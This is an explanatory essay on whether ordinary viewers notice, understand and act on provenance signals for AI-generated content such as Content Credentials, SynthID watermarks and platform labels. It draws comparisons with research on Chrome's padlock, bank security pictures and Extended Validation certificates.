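# Do ordinary people act on provenance signals for AI-generated content?

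## What a provenance signal is and what it asks of a person

A provenance signal is a mark, record or notice that lets a viewer or a piece of software learn where a picture, video or recording came from or how it was made. The main signals for AI-generated content are signed records attached to a file, invisible watermarks in the content itself, and visible labels such as "AI-generated". Technology companies add them to help people judge realistic synthetic media, and some governments now require them. The EU's AI Act requires clear labels on deepfakes from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Whether the signals help depends on what people do when they encounter one. Browser makers faced the same problem much earlier, when they began showing non-experts small signs of whether a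 website was secure.

On 5 October 2026 an account on X posted a video of a large ship vanishing under a wave, with a comment that treated the footage as real and marvelled that sailors had ever crossed such an ocean with medieval technology. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced the clip back to at least March, when an Instagram account devoted to AI had posted a copy with a small AI label and a caption saying it was AI-generated. A platform attaches its label to a post, so the label doesn't carry over when someone saves the video and uploads it elsewhere.

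### Manifests, watermarks and labels

The signed record holds the most information. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation, publishes an open technical standard for such records. They are known publicly as Content Credentials, and the record attached to a particular file is called a manifest. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares the manifest to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file.

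When a camera, an editing program or an AI generator saves a file, it records which tool made the file, when, and whether AI was involved. It adds a hash, a number computed from the content that changes if the content changes. Then it signs the whole record, called a manifest, with a private cryptographic key. Other software can later recompute the hash, check the signature, and look up the signer on a list of trusted signers. If everything matches, the viewer learns that this signer made these statements about this exact file and that nobody has altered either since. A screenshot of a signed picture is a new file with no manifest.

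A watermark (here always an invisible one, unless called visible) is a signal embedded in the pixels or the sound. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses for its own AI images. An encoder makes changes to the finished image that are too small for people to see, and a decoder later looks for those changes. The watermark has to survive compression and other everyday handling, and the decoder should rarely detect one in an unmarked image; the paper's comparison tests set the false alarm rate at one in a thousand. Because the watermark is part of the image, it can survive a screenshot that would destroy a manifest. But it carries very little data, sometimes only a reference number that points to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

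People cannot see such a mark, so they have to use a tool to check for it. Google explains that in the Gemini app, the user uploads a clip of at most 90 seconds and asks whether Google AI made it. The answer might be "SynthID detected within the audio between 10-20 secs", with nothing found in the visuals. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a standalone detector on 7 October 2026, two days after the clip of the ship appeared on X. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says the detector covers content from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. ByteDance is not on the list, and one of the tools that Lead Stories used named a ByteDance model as the clip's probable source. If that guess is right, a careful person who uploaded the clip to Google's detector would probably have got no match, and could easily have taken that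 as a sign that the clip was real.

The tools Lead Stories used, by contrast, analyze the content itself to estimate how likely it is to be AI-generated. Their estimates for the ship were 81.1% and 99%. Gowal and colleagues consider such detectors generally less reliable than provenance methods, and add that even a perfect detector usually couldn't identify the content's precise origin.

An AI label is a notice to viewers that someone made or altered the content with AI, and it is the only one of these signals that people see without asking for it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people talk about low-quality AI content, lists the wording on major platforms: "AI-generated" on TikTok, "altered or synthetic content" on YouTube, and "AI info" on Meta's services. The platform may be relying on the uploader's own declaration, a manifest or a watermark, and the viewer usually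 cannot tell which. Even a correct label may not show how much of the content is AI-generated. C2PA warns designers that "Made with AI" does not distinguish a picture generated entirely by AI from one where somebody retouched a small detail.

Provenance signals describe how a file was made, not whether a claim someone makes with it is true. Someone could post a genuine photograph of a 2019 flood, manifest intact, as this morning's news. A reader who opens the manifest may notice the date, but one who sees only the icon learns just that the photograph has a valid record. A charity could also illustrate a correct statistic with a synthetic picture, and the statistic would still be correct if the picture were accurately labelled as AI-generated. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), writing for Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, state in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that validated provenance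 does not prove content true and that its value depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. C2PA acknowledges in its own explainer that provenance information "alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". Reading "AI-generated" as "false" is therefore a mistake, and apparently one common enough to matter. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of platform labelling under EU law, cites research in which labels reduced belief in true claims that came with AI-made content.

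### Passive and active, positive and negative

Lorrie Faith Cranor, a computer security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the field a vocabulary for how signals reach people. Her paper *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) places security messages on a scale from passive to active. A passive indicator, such as an icon that changes colour, appears beside the content without interrupting the user. An active warning interrupts the user and requires a choice before they can continue. Her example is Firefox, which would not load a suspected phishing page until the user clicked to override the warning.

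AI labels and the Content Credentials icon are at the passive end by design. C2PA asks for a first-level indicator that is "unobtrusive to the surrounding content". People who look further can find a short summary, the file's detailed history and a forensic view.

There is a decent argument for small labels that don't interrupt people. Cranor advises designers to weigh how severe a hazard is, how often people encounter it, and how much depends on their response. Frequent interruptions over minor hazards lead people to ignore those warnings and then similar ones about serious hazards. This weakening of response with repetition is called habituation. Google DeepMind illustrates its detector with a video of a raccoon eating a sandwich, and if a platform halted the scroll for every video like that, users would soon swipe the warnings away without reading them. But with small labels, the rare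 harmful fake is marked the same way as the raccoon video, in the form that people most easily miss.

Signals can also be positive or negative. A positive indicator, such as the padlock in a browser or a Content Credentials icon on a newspaper's photograph, marks something as in order. A negative indicator, such as a phishing warning, marks something as a reason for care. Many viewers will take an AI label as a negative indicator even where the platform intends a neutral description.

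Someone who wants to deceive people can easily leave off a positive indicator. The viewer is then safe only if she expects the icon, remembers to look for it, notices that it is missing and draws a conclusion from its absence. Cranor cites user studies in which some people had never noticed the browser's lock icon, and such people would not notice if it were missing.

Even a viewer who notices that a credential is missing can infer little from it unless credentials are common. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of genuine news photographs carry valid credentials and no fakes do. A missing credential then multiplies the odds that a photograph is fake by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If 95% of genuine photographs carried credentials, it would multiply the odds by 20. C2PA's own advice on missing credentials is unsettled. Its deployment guidance recommends treating content without them cautiously.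 In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust such content, and adds that nobody should judge trustworthiness purely on whether an item uses credentials.

The absence of a negative indicator also causes a problem, but the opposite one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a laboratory study of labelled faces, cites earlier work by Pennycook and colleagues on the implied truth effect, in which people often treat content without a warning as if someone had verified it. Labelling only some of the AI content in a feed may therefore make an unlabelled fake more believable than if nothing were labelled.

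### From signal to protection

Cranor built her framework on a model from research into physical warnings. A person receives a communication, and their behaviour depends on a series of mental steps, each of which can fail. She intended the framework as a checklist for finding those failures. For provenance signals, it reduces to five conditions: the signal has to be present, and the person has to notice, understand, believe and act on it.

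Presence covers both whether a platform applied a label and what Cranor calls interference, where an attacker or a technical fault blocks or fakes the message. In her scheme, noticing a signal means a person must switch attention to it and keep it there long enough to take the signal in. The face study gave participants four seconds per item, and people scrolling a feed typically spend less.

Understanding a provenance signal means knowing both what it means and what to do about it. C2PA admits that most people will not yet know its "Cr" icon, and it advises publishers to explain the icon in plain words next to the content. Belief is harder to design for, because a viewer can understand a label and still think it is wrong, perhaps because earlier labels were, or think it is irrelevant. People who came to do something else also resent the delay of reading it.

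Cranor added capability to the older model because secure systems sometimes rely on people to do things they cannot do. Someone watching a clip inside a phone app may have no convenient way to check it for a watermark, and may not know what a result of "not detected" implies. She also cautions that people skip and repeat steps, so the sequence is a simplification.

A viewer can act on a provenance signal in several ways. He might withhold belief, which nobody else can observe, or decide not to share the post, which a platform can count. He might open the details behind the icon, though that protects him only if what he reads changes what he does. He might leave the app and check elsewhere. If the video shows a supposed relative asking for money or a celebrity recommending an investment, he might refuse to pay, and in that case only refusing protects him. These actions differ enough that finding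 an effect on sharing does not establish an effect on payments.

The figures below are invented to illustrate how quickly the losses add up. They cover 1,000 people who each encounter a deceptive AI video, and the last row combines belief and action.

| Step | Share who pass it | Viewers left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal is present | 60% | 600 |
| Viewer notices it | 40% | 240 |
| Viewer understands it | 50% | 120 |
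| Viewer believes it and acts on it | 50% | 60 |

Each percentage applies only to the people who passed the step in the row above, so the shares multiply: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06. The signal protects only 6% of viewers, although none of the four shares looks very low. A law that put a label on every such video would raise the figure to 10%. Doubling the share who notice the label, with coverage left at 60%, would raise it to 12%, and doing both would raise it to 20%. To protect half the viewers, all four shares would have to reach about 84%.

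This estimate may overstate the label's benefit. It treats the 400 people who saw no label as merely unprotected, but the implied truth effect may have made some of them more likely to believe the video. On the other hand, it leaves out other sources of help, such as a friend's comment under the post or a platform taking the video down.

### Why browsers are a fair comparison

In an earlier version of its explainer, C2PA compares its system to the one that issues security certificates to websites. Before a website can get a certificate, a certification authority checks that the applicant controls the site's domain name. C2PA relies on the same kind of authority to check who receives the credentials that sign manifests. In both systems, software establishes a cryptographic fact, and a designer then has to make it useful to someone who knows no cryptography and is busy paying a bill or watching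 a video. Browser makers and academic researchers have tested that last step for websites on real users many times, far more often than anyone has tested Content Credentials.

AI labels differ from browser warnings in that often there is no right response to a post. If a login page does not belong to the bank, nobody should type a password into it, and a researcher can count the people who do. But someone who enjoys the ship video knowing that a model made it has lost nothing. Someone who passes it on as evidence about medieval seafaring has spread a mistake, and so has someone who tells friends that real storm footage is fake because the editor used an AI tool to clean up the sound. A browser study can reasonably score a warning by how many people it stopped at a fake page. If researchers scored AI labels the same way, the highest score could go to a label that makes people doubt everything.

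## The browser padlock and why Chrome removed it

Until 2023, Chrome showed a small padlock beside the address of almost every page its users opened. The padlock appeared when a page loaded over HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between the browser and the site. It meant that nobody on the network between them could read or change the traffic, and that the site controlled the domain name in the address bar. The padlock did not show whether the site's owner was honest. Ma, Reynolds and colleagues, in *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, give the example of a fraudulent site at irs-enforcement.com that demands payment. With a valid certificate, such a site would get the same padlock as a bank.

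Many people misunderstood the padlock to mean that the site itself was safe, but for some years sites with a padlock usually were. Felt, Reeder and colleagues write in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, the 2016 study behind a redesign of Chrome's icons, that getting a valid certificate used to be too much trouble for a typical phishing site (a fake page built to steal passwords or card numbers).

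### From Netscape to Chrome 117

The lock dates from early versions of Netscape in the 1990s, when encrypted pages were rare. At one point Internet Explorer showed users an alert when a connection was secure. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that as late as 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS. Chrome at that time gave unencrypted pages a neutral icon, so users had to notice that the lock was missing.

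Google then began to reverse the scheme. Chromium Blog's *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (2016) announced that from January 2017 Chrome would mark unencrypted pages as not secure if they collected passwords or card details. On 17 May 2018, Emily Schechter, a product manager for Chrome security, set out the full plan in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators*. She argued that users should be able to assume that the web is safe, so Chrome would phase out its positive indicators until "the default unmarked state is secure". That September, Chrome 69 would remove the word "Secure" beside the lock. A month later, Chrome 70 would turn the "not secure" notice red when somebody typed into an unencrypted page.

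The lock itself lasted another five years. In May 2023 Google announced that Chrome 117, due that September, would replace it with the "tune" icon, a pair of sliders commonly used for settings. Chrome would show no icon on iPhones, where tapping the lock did nothing. By then more than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, so the lock did little to distinguish one page from another. Clicking the tune icon still shows a small lock next to the connection details, and Chrome still warns about unencrypted pages.

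### What 1,880 Chrome users made of the lock

Google also had evidence that people misread the padlock. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022) surveyed 1,880 people in the United States who had used Chrome in the past week. Each person saw a still image of a browser open at an online plant shop they had never visited. The image showed a phone or desktop screen, with a padlock, the tune icon or no icon beside the address. Respondents were shown a device they said they used, the icon was assigned at random, and roughly 300 people saw each of the six versions. They rated whether the shop seemed trustworthy and secure and whether they would probably continue with their order, then briefly explained their judgement. Phone and desktop results did not differ significantly.

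At the end, all participants saw the padlock and ticked every meaning they thought it had. Only 11% ticked connection security alone. Another 59% ticked it along with other protections, and 30% ticked only other protections, such as a defence against phishing. The most common answer, at 74%, was "the website is secure".

Google cited the 11% figure in its public case for dropping the lock, but that count excluded anyone who ticked that it was safe to enter data on the site, as about half of respondents did. When Felt and colleagues sorted free-text answers from 2015, they put "safe to enter data" under connection security, their most accurate category. Their respondents also seemed far better informed. Only about 3% of the 733 who described the green lock wrote that it meant the site was trustworthy. However, 90% of that sample was male, and many had come through technology news sites. An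 open question also misses beliefs that people don't think to write down, and more than a third gave general answers about security that could mean either a secure connection or a trustworthy site. A list of tempting answers has the opposite bias, since it can prompt people to choose beliefs they wouldn't have volunteered. The share of users who expected too much of the lock is probably well above 3% and somewhat below 89%. Strict scoring and tempting options don't as easily explain the 30% who failed to choose the right answer when it was listed.

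The icon had a large effect on what people said they would do.

| Icon beside the address | Would probably order | Mentioned the lock or its absence | Would order, among those who mentioned it | Would order, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 44% | 89% | 63% |
| Tune icon | 53% | 23% | 21% | about 63% |
| None | 50% | 26% | 17% | 61% |

von Zezschwitz and colleagues do not give the bottom-right figure's counterpart for the tune icon, but it follows from the others: (53 − 0.23 × 21) / 0.77 is about 63. So people who never brought up the padlock were about equally willing to order whichever icon they saw, and nearly all the difference came from those who did bring it up. "This website isn't trustworthy because there isn't a lock symbol before the URL," wrote one. Some caution is in order about the last two columns, because they sort people by the reasons they gave. Somebody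 who had already decided to order may have cited the lock afterwards as a justification. The overall fall from 74% to 53% or 50% doesn't have this weakness, since chance decided who saw which icon.

The middle column is also relevant to the problem with positive indicators. Random assignment should have made the three groups similar, so about 44% of each would have mentioned a lock if they had seen one. Only 23% to 26% mentioned that it was missing. This suggests that about 40 to 50% of the people who would have cited a lock didn't mention its absence, even though they were being asked to judge the site's security. The shop was legitimate, so those who did react turned away from an honest seller.

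The researchers next asked people where they would click to learn more. Half of those who had seen a padlock clicked on it. Only 6% clicked on the web address, the part of the screen most likely to reveal a fake site. Everyone then saw the panel behind the icon, which confirmed that the connection was secure. Among people who had remarked on the missing lock, willingness to order jumped to 78%. The panel was accurate, but Chrome would have shown the same words for a phishing site with a valid certificate.

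### How phishing sites got the padlock

By the time of that survey, most phishing sites had a padlock. PhishLabs, a company that tracks phishing, attributed the rise to free certificates and the general spread of HTTPS, which browsers had encouraged by warning users about sites without it. The cheapest kind of certificate requires only proof of control over a domain name, which criminals can provide for any domain they register.

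PhishLabs found that 25% of phishing sites used HTTPS in the third quarter of 2017 and 49% did a year later, according to Engadget's *Half of phishing sites trick you into thinking they're 'secure'* (2018). The share had levelled off at 83% by the first quarter of 2021, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021) from APWG, an anti-phishing industry association. Of the certificates on those sites, 94.5% were of the basic, domain-only kind. In 2023 the Chromium Blog reported that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and therefore displayed the lock. The FBI had been telling the public since 2019 not to trust a site just because it displayed the lock.

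By a rough calculation, the padlock became a much weaker sign that a site was legitimate. In 2016 a little over half of page loads used HTTPS, and the following year a quarter of phishing sites did, so seeing a padlock about doubled the odds that a site was legitimate (0.5 / 0.25). With HTTPS on 95% of page loads and 83% of phishing sites, the padlock multiplied those odds by only about 1.14. These figures mix page loads with sites and come from different years, so they indicate only the direction and rough size of the change. A missing padlock was still informative. 17% of phishing sites lacked one, against 5% of page loads, which more than triples the odds that a site is fake and is a decent reason to keep the "not secure" warning while dropping the lock.

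Did the padlock actually help phishers, or did it merely stop hindering them? Ma and colleagues tried to find out by phishing 266 staff of a university's IT organization in March 2018. An email warned them that somebody might have compromised their device and told them to log in at illinois-abuse.com, where they found a copy of the university's login page. Half got an HTTPS link and half an unencrypted one. Among people who opened the email, 72% of the HTTPS group visited the site, against 60% of the others. Of those who visited, 68% entered a password on the HTTPS version and 56% on the other. (The paper's abstract gives 58% instead of 68%, but its own counts are 32 of 47.)

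Other researchers, including the Google team, cite this as evidence that HTTPS indicators made people more likely to fall for phishing, but neither gap was statistically significant. If HTTPS had no effect, chance alone would produce gaps this large about 17% of the time for visits and 31% for passwords. The gap in visits also depends on counting only people who opened the email. Fewer people in the HTTPS group opened it, and HTTPS can't explain that because they hadn't yet seen the link. Counting every email sent, 38% of the HTTPS group and 37% of the other group visited. Visitors see the padlock only after clicking, so the password figures are a better test of its effect. But a study would need about 230 visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 56% and 68%, and this one had 45 and 47. The participants were also IT workers, who may be harder to fool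 than most people. The result is consistent with the padlock helping phishers, but equally consistent with it having no effect.

### People look at the lock, if somebody asks them to

Eye-tracking research suggests that people do look at small icons, so overlooking them doesn't seem to explain all this. In *Gathering evidence*, Whalen and Inkpen (2005) recorded where people looked during secure online transactions and found that they commonly viewed the lock. But they almost never clicked on it and rarely used certificate information. They also stopped looking for security information once they had signed in, which is sensible if the sign-in page is genuine.

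In Whalen and Inkpen's experiment, about two thirds of participants looked at the lock after the researchers had prompted them to think about security, according to the summary in *Why phishing still works* (Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson, 2015). *Real-World Decision Making* (Kelley and Bertenthal, 2016) reports that Whalen and Inkpen found no security-directed behaviour without the prompt.

Alsharnouby and colleagues ran an eye-tracking study in which they told 21 people to look for phishing sites. The participants caught 53% of the fakes and spent very little time looking at security indicators, although those who looked longer at the browser's own controls did better. For one fake, the researchers bought the domain cartelon.ca, a misspelling of their university's carleton.ca, and an ordinary certificate for it. They put a copy of a university site there, and 13 of the 21 participants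 judged it genuine, rating their certainty at 4.6 out of 5 on average.

Kelley and Bertenthal paid 214 people recruited online a bonus for quick, correct decisions about whether to log in. When the researchers removed a site's encryption, participants showed little awareness of the change. When they changed the address to an impostor's, participants relied mainly on whether there was a lock, and mouse movements showed that they searched a fake site less if it displayed security indicators. This is perhaps the best evidence that a padlock could do harm by leading people to stop checking sooner. The payment scheme may have encouraged some of that haste, because participants lost twenty seconds for refusing to log in to a safe site and only ten for logging in to an unsafe one.

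The 2022 survey probably overstates how much the lock sways people on an ordinary day. Participants were told to inspect a page for trustworthiness, which is when people are most likely to look at the lock. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspect that in real browsing people seldom think about the lock or make any conscious decision about trust, and that a shopper who wants the goods is more likely to continue. Respondents also only said what they would do, without having to act on it. In the 2007 bank study described in the next section, the missing lock led nobody to withhold a password.

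Chrome's own field experiment gives limited support to the same conclusion. In 2021 Google replaced the lock with a neutral icon for some users, who opened the panel behind it more often and expressed no confusion. But the Chromium Blog gives no figures for purchases or logins, so it doesn't show whether shops lost customers. The survey's findings on what people think the lock means are more reliable. Drawing attention to a padlock may exaggerate its influence, but that doesn't explain why so many people who were looking at one misunderstood it.

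### What to expect of an "authentic" mark

Like the padlock, the Content Credentials icon is a passive, positive indicator based on a cryptographic check that is narrower than most people would guess. If the icon becomes familiar, many viewers will probably take it to mean that the picture is true, when it means only that the file has a valid record from a particular signer. A mark with the word "authentic" on it would encourage that misreading even more. The people most at risk would be those who rely on the mark without understanding it. In Google's survey, 88% of the respondents who mentioned the padlock and misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who mentioned it and understood it.

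A provenance mark has to be cheap and automatic for honest users to adopt it widely, and the padlock's history also suggests that forgers will then get it too. The share of phishing sites using HTTPS rose from 25% to 83% in about three and a half years. A forger could get a genuine signature on a misleading file without breaking any cryptography, much as a phisher can get a genuine certificate for a misleading address.

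While the mark is still uncommon, teaching people to expect it could harm honest people. An attentive viewer may distrust a real photograph because the witness's phone doesn't sign files, just as some respondents distrusted a real plant shop.

Chrome had a way out of this that may not be open to media platforms. It could leave the safe state unmarked because nearly every page had become encrypted, and because an unencrypted connection is a risk in itself, whoever runs the site. A photograph without a manifest carries no comparable risk. Billions of honest pictures predate the standard and will never have one, so a warning on every file without credentials would mostly be a false alarm. (How browsers made encryption the default is a matter for the section on who should do the checking.)

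Users also lost very little when Chrome removed the lock, because encryption protects them whether or not they look at an icon. But the manifest attached to a signed photograph protects viewers only if a person or a program, such as the platform's software, reads it.

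## Security pictures and company names at login

A padlock looks the same on every site, so a customer can't use it to check that she has reached her own bank. In the 2000s, banks and browser makers introduced two signals meant to help. Banks asked each customer to choose a picture and displayed it at each login. Browsers began to show a company's legal name beside the web address if the company had bought an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, for which the issuer checks the business as well as the domain. A fake site would normally lack the picture or the name, so the signals protected only people who noticed it was missing.

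With the picture system, a customer typed her username on one page, and the next page showed her picture above the password box. The bank told her to stop if the picture wasn't there. Bank of America called its version SiteKey. Finextra's *Bank of America makes two factor authentication compulsory* reports that the bank, which had 14.5 million online customers, required it in every state where it was available. Bank of America told customers that if they recognised their SiteKey, "you'll know for sure" that the site was genuine, even though an attacker who sat between the customer and the bank could capture the picture and display it.

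### Sixty-seven bank customers and three clues

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Stuart Schechter (not Emily Schechter of Chrome), Dhamija and colleagues tested whether customers would stop logging in when the picture was missing. They asked 67 customers of one bank to do small tasks on its website, such as looking up the date of their last statement. Of these, 28 used their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor with a test account, and 20 of those 39 also read that the doctor was concerned about security.

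Software on the laptop altered the pages while keeping the real connection secure. During the third task, it removed the padlock and the "https" from the browser. During the fourth, it also replaced the customer's picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" picture feature, under a heading that misspelt "maintenance". During the fifth, people saw a full-page Internet Explorer 7 warning that advised them to close the site, instead of the password page.

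| Clue | Own account: entered password | Playing a role: entered password | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" missing | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 | 63 of 63 |
| Picture missing | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 | 58 of 60 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 22 of 35 | 30 of 57 |

The totals shrink because the researchers excluded anyone whose response they couldn't confirm. Nobody mentioned the missing padlock when asked whether the task had caused any difficulty. The two people who stopped when the picture was missing were both using their own accounts and gave the missing picture as their reason.

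People with their own money at risk stopped significantly sooner across the three clues than the role players did (p = 0.037), and most of the difference came from the warning page. Telling role players that the doctor cared about security didn't make them more careful. Of the 17 who were told this, 12 typed the password after the warning, compared with 10 of the 18 who had read nothing about security. Many other studies also use invented accounts, so they probably make people look more careless than they are.

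The setting may also have encouraged carelessness. Nearly all the participants were students doing tasks in a Harvard classroom for $25. Three people had refused to take part because of privacy concerns, and they might have been among the most cautious. But the researchers also turned away eleven of the bank's customers who didn't know about the picture or had never used it, so the sample was better informed than the bank's customers in general. With only 25 people, the 92% who ignored the missing picture is consistent with a true figure of about 74% to 99%. We also can't tell from the table how much better the warning page works than the picture, because everyone saw the clues in the same order and the first two may have made people suspicious before they saw the warning page.

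A positive indicator can do harm. One participant explained that he ignored the browser's warning and entered his password because he then saw his correct security picture.

### Studies in which more people stopped

In later studies, more people reacted when their security picture was missing. For *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, Lee and Bauer recruited 482 people online to use an invented bank from home. Most logged in five times over at least five days. Every login page reminded them not to enter a password if they didn't recognise their picture. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture, and 73% still entered their passwords.

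Lee and Bauer also tried to make the picture harder to overlook. Making it nine times the usual size did not help, and neither did having people click on it or copy a word from it. Only blinking seemed to help. When the blinking picture disappeared, 57% of people still entered their passwords, compared with 75% for the ordinary picture. But this difference was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.044) and was one of eleven comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. When the picture blinked, came from the customer's own files and required a click, 74% still entered their passwords after it disappeared. Most people said afterwards that they had looked at the picture before logging in, so overlooking it may not have been the problem.

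Banking pictures worked best in a study of a phone app. In *Personalized Security Indicators to Detect Application Phishing Attacks in Mobile Platforms*, Marforio, Masti and colleagues (2015) gave 221 people an app for an invented bank and simulated an attack at the fourth login. Of the 165 who had chosen a picture, 82 withheld their passwords. Among those shown a wrong picture from their own photo gallery, 59% entered their passwords, compared with 45% of those shown no picture, a difference that could be chance. All 56 people in a comparison group without pictures entered their passwords, almost inevitably, because they saw an exact copy of the normal login screen.

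Half of these people stopped, while almost none of the bank customers did. Marforio and colleagues suggest this is because a phone's login screen has so few elements that a picture stands out. Their participants had also read instructions about the picture only about a week earlier, and most were under thirty. In a third study, summarised by Lee and Bauer, Herzberg and Margulies found that about 60% of computer science students detected fake login pages that lacked their picture. Those students knew that attacks were coming and earned bonus marks for spotting them, and the researchers discarded the results of students who didn't try. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but a quarter to three fifths of people reacted when they had recent instructions, a simple screen or a reward.

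For a bank, that still means many stolen passwords. In June 2015, SecureIDNews' *BofA, Chase adding authentication mechanisms* reported that Bank of America would move away from SiteKey and let customers enter their username and password on one page.

### Chrome takes away the company name

EV certificates were more informative than a picture. Before issuing one, a certification authority checked that the company legally existed, verified its address and phone number, and confirmed that the person ordering the certificate was authorized to do so. Desktop browsers then displayed the company's legal name and usually its country next to the web address, as in "PayPal, Inc. [US]". Customers didn't always know the legal name. For example, the budgeting site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc."

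Laboratory studies in the 2000s suggested that showing the company name didn't protect people, but they covered a few dozen participants and early versions of the design. Google could test it during people's ordinary browsing. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment from 15 to 28 January 2019 in which Chrome hid the name for 1% of users and kept it for another 1%, with millions of people in each group. Users who lost the name still saw a padlock on the same sites.

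If people relied on the name, some of those who no longer saw it should have hesitated. The researchers therefore measured how long people stayed on a page and how often they left it, closed the tab, went back, reloaded, downloaded a file, submitted a form or let Chrome fill in a saved credit card. None of these changed significantly. People submitted forms on 43.45% of visits with the name and 43.49% without it. They accepted Chrome's offer to fill in card details 55.5% of the time with the name and 55.9% without it.

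The experiment was also large enough that it could have missed only a small minority of careful shoppers. The 95% confidence interval for forms allows for a fall of at most 0.3 percentage points, or about one submission in 145. For card details the limit is looser, about one in 46.

There were two exceptions. The first was that people who saw the company name opened the panel behind it on 0.25% of page loads, compared with 0.02% for those who saw only the padlock. They did very little once it was open, so many of the extra clicks may have been idle curiosity, or accidents because the name was a large target. The second was at one of the twenty most popular EV sites, where people who didn't see the name made an average of 14.3 visits, compared with 18.6 for those who did. This difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

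Before the correction, four of the twenty sites besides that second exception also had significantly fewer visits. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference, whether an increase or a decrease. Some people may have avoided those sites, or the group without the name may have browsed less overall. The site figures didn't adjust for each group's total browsing. In the main data, which did, EV sites accounted for 6.18% of page visits in both groups.

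Thompson and colleagues designed the experiment to resemble an attack with a perfect copy of a site, where the missing name is the only clue. But the sites were genuine, and the name disappeared from all of them at once, so an attentive user could reasonably have blamed a browser update. Someone who found the name missing only at her bank might have been more suspicious. The experiment is strong evidence that few people require the name before continuing, but weaker evidence about how they would respond to a fake site.

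### Fourteen versions of the address bar

The same researchers also tested whether a better design would help. They surveyed about 3,000 people using screenshots of login pages with 14 versions of the address bar. Some versions were existing designs and others were new or deliberately wrong. None made a significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in.

Five versions varied the country shown beside the company name. Americans saw a PayPal page and Britons an HSBC page, labelled with the correct country, no country, Mexico, Russia or Brazil. When participants explained their feelings, at most 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group mentioned a strange country code. One person who noticed it wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." Two more versions compared Safari's old display, which showed the company's name, with its new one,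 which showed only the site's domain in green.

The last seven versions showed a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, an address that belongs to tinyurl.com. One used the ordinary design, and the other six emphasised the real domain in different ways. Asked to identify the website, 85% of people said it was Google. Among people who explained their answers, 23% found the address odd in the ordinary design, compared with 27% to 33% in the six alternatives. This is a faint sign that emphasis helped, but the groups were too small to establish an improvement of that size, and most people were unconcerned even with the best design.

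### A genuine certificate for the wrong Stripe

An attacker could also obtain the company name without forging anything. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The well-known payment processor of that name is incorporated in Delaware, but each American state keeps its own register, so a name taken in one state may be free in another. Carroll then bought an EV certificate for his company from Comodo. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes him as saying that the process took less than an hour of his time and cost about $177.

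Every check had worked as intended, and every statement in the certificate was true. Browsers showed the same name and country for both companies. Safari was worse because it displayed the company name in place of the web address (Willison, 2017, *12th December 2017*), so an attacker would not have needed a convincing domain. Another researcher obtained an EV certificate for a company he had named "Identity Verified".

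Comodo revoked Carroll's certificate in March 2018, then apologised. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) calls the revocation an error because he had made no known attempt to deceive anyone. That April another issuer, GoDaddy, sold his company a second certificate and revoked that one too. Some people on a Mozilla mailing list then argued that the certificate correctly described a real business and that GoDaddy had no grounds for revoking it. Hardeman (2018), in *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, replied that a true statement can still mislead, because almost anyone who sees "Stripe" will think of the payment company.

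I'd never expect a register of companies to settle that dispute.

A company register records which companies exist, but not which one the public associates with a name. A certificate issuer that tried to decide this would have to judge which businesses are famous enough to own a name. A publisher's name on a signed photograph would raise the same problem.

### The argument over removal

Chrome 77 moved the company name out of the address bar in September 2019 and into the panel behind the lock. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explained that people did not appear to make safer choices because of the name. The name also took up space, could be confusing, and didn't fit Chrome's plan to treat secure connections as normal. Thayer (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, announced the same change for Firefox 70, citing doubts that users notice when a positive indicator is absent. He added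 that 18 months had passed without a fix for the problem Carroll had exposed. In a reply, one person objected to the word "relocate", since only "a few geeks" would find the name in its new place. This seems right, given how rarely people opened that panel in Chrome's experiment.

The companies that sold EV certificates wanted browsers to improve the display instead. PKI Consortium's *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* argues that sites with EV certificates were unusually safe. It cites research in which they made up 7% of harmless sites with certificates but only 0.4% of phishing sites. It also says that some users do notice the company name, and that others never had a fair chance to learn it because browsers kept changing the design. It compares this with stop signs, which it says drivers obey because the signs are standardised and everyone learns what they mean.

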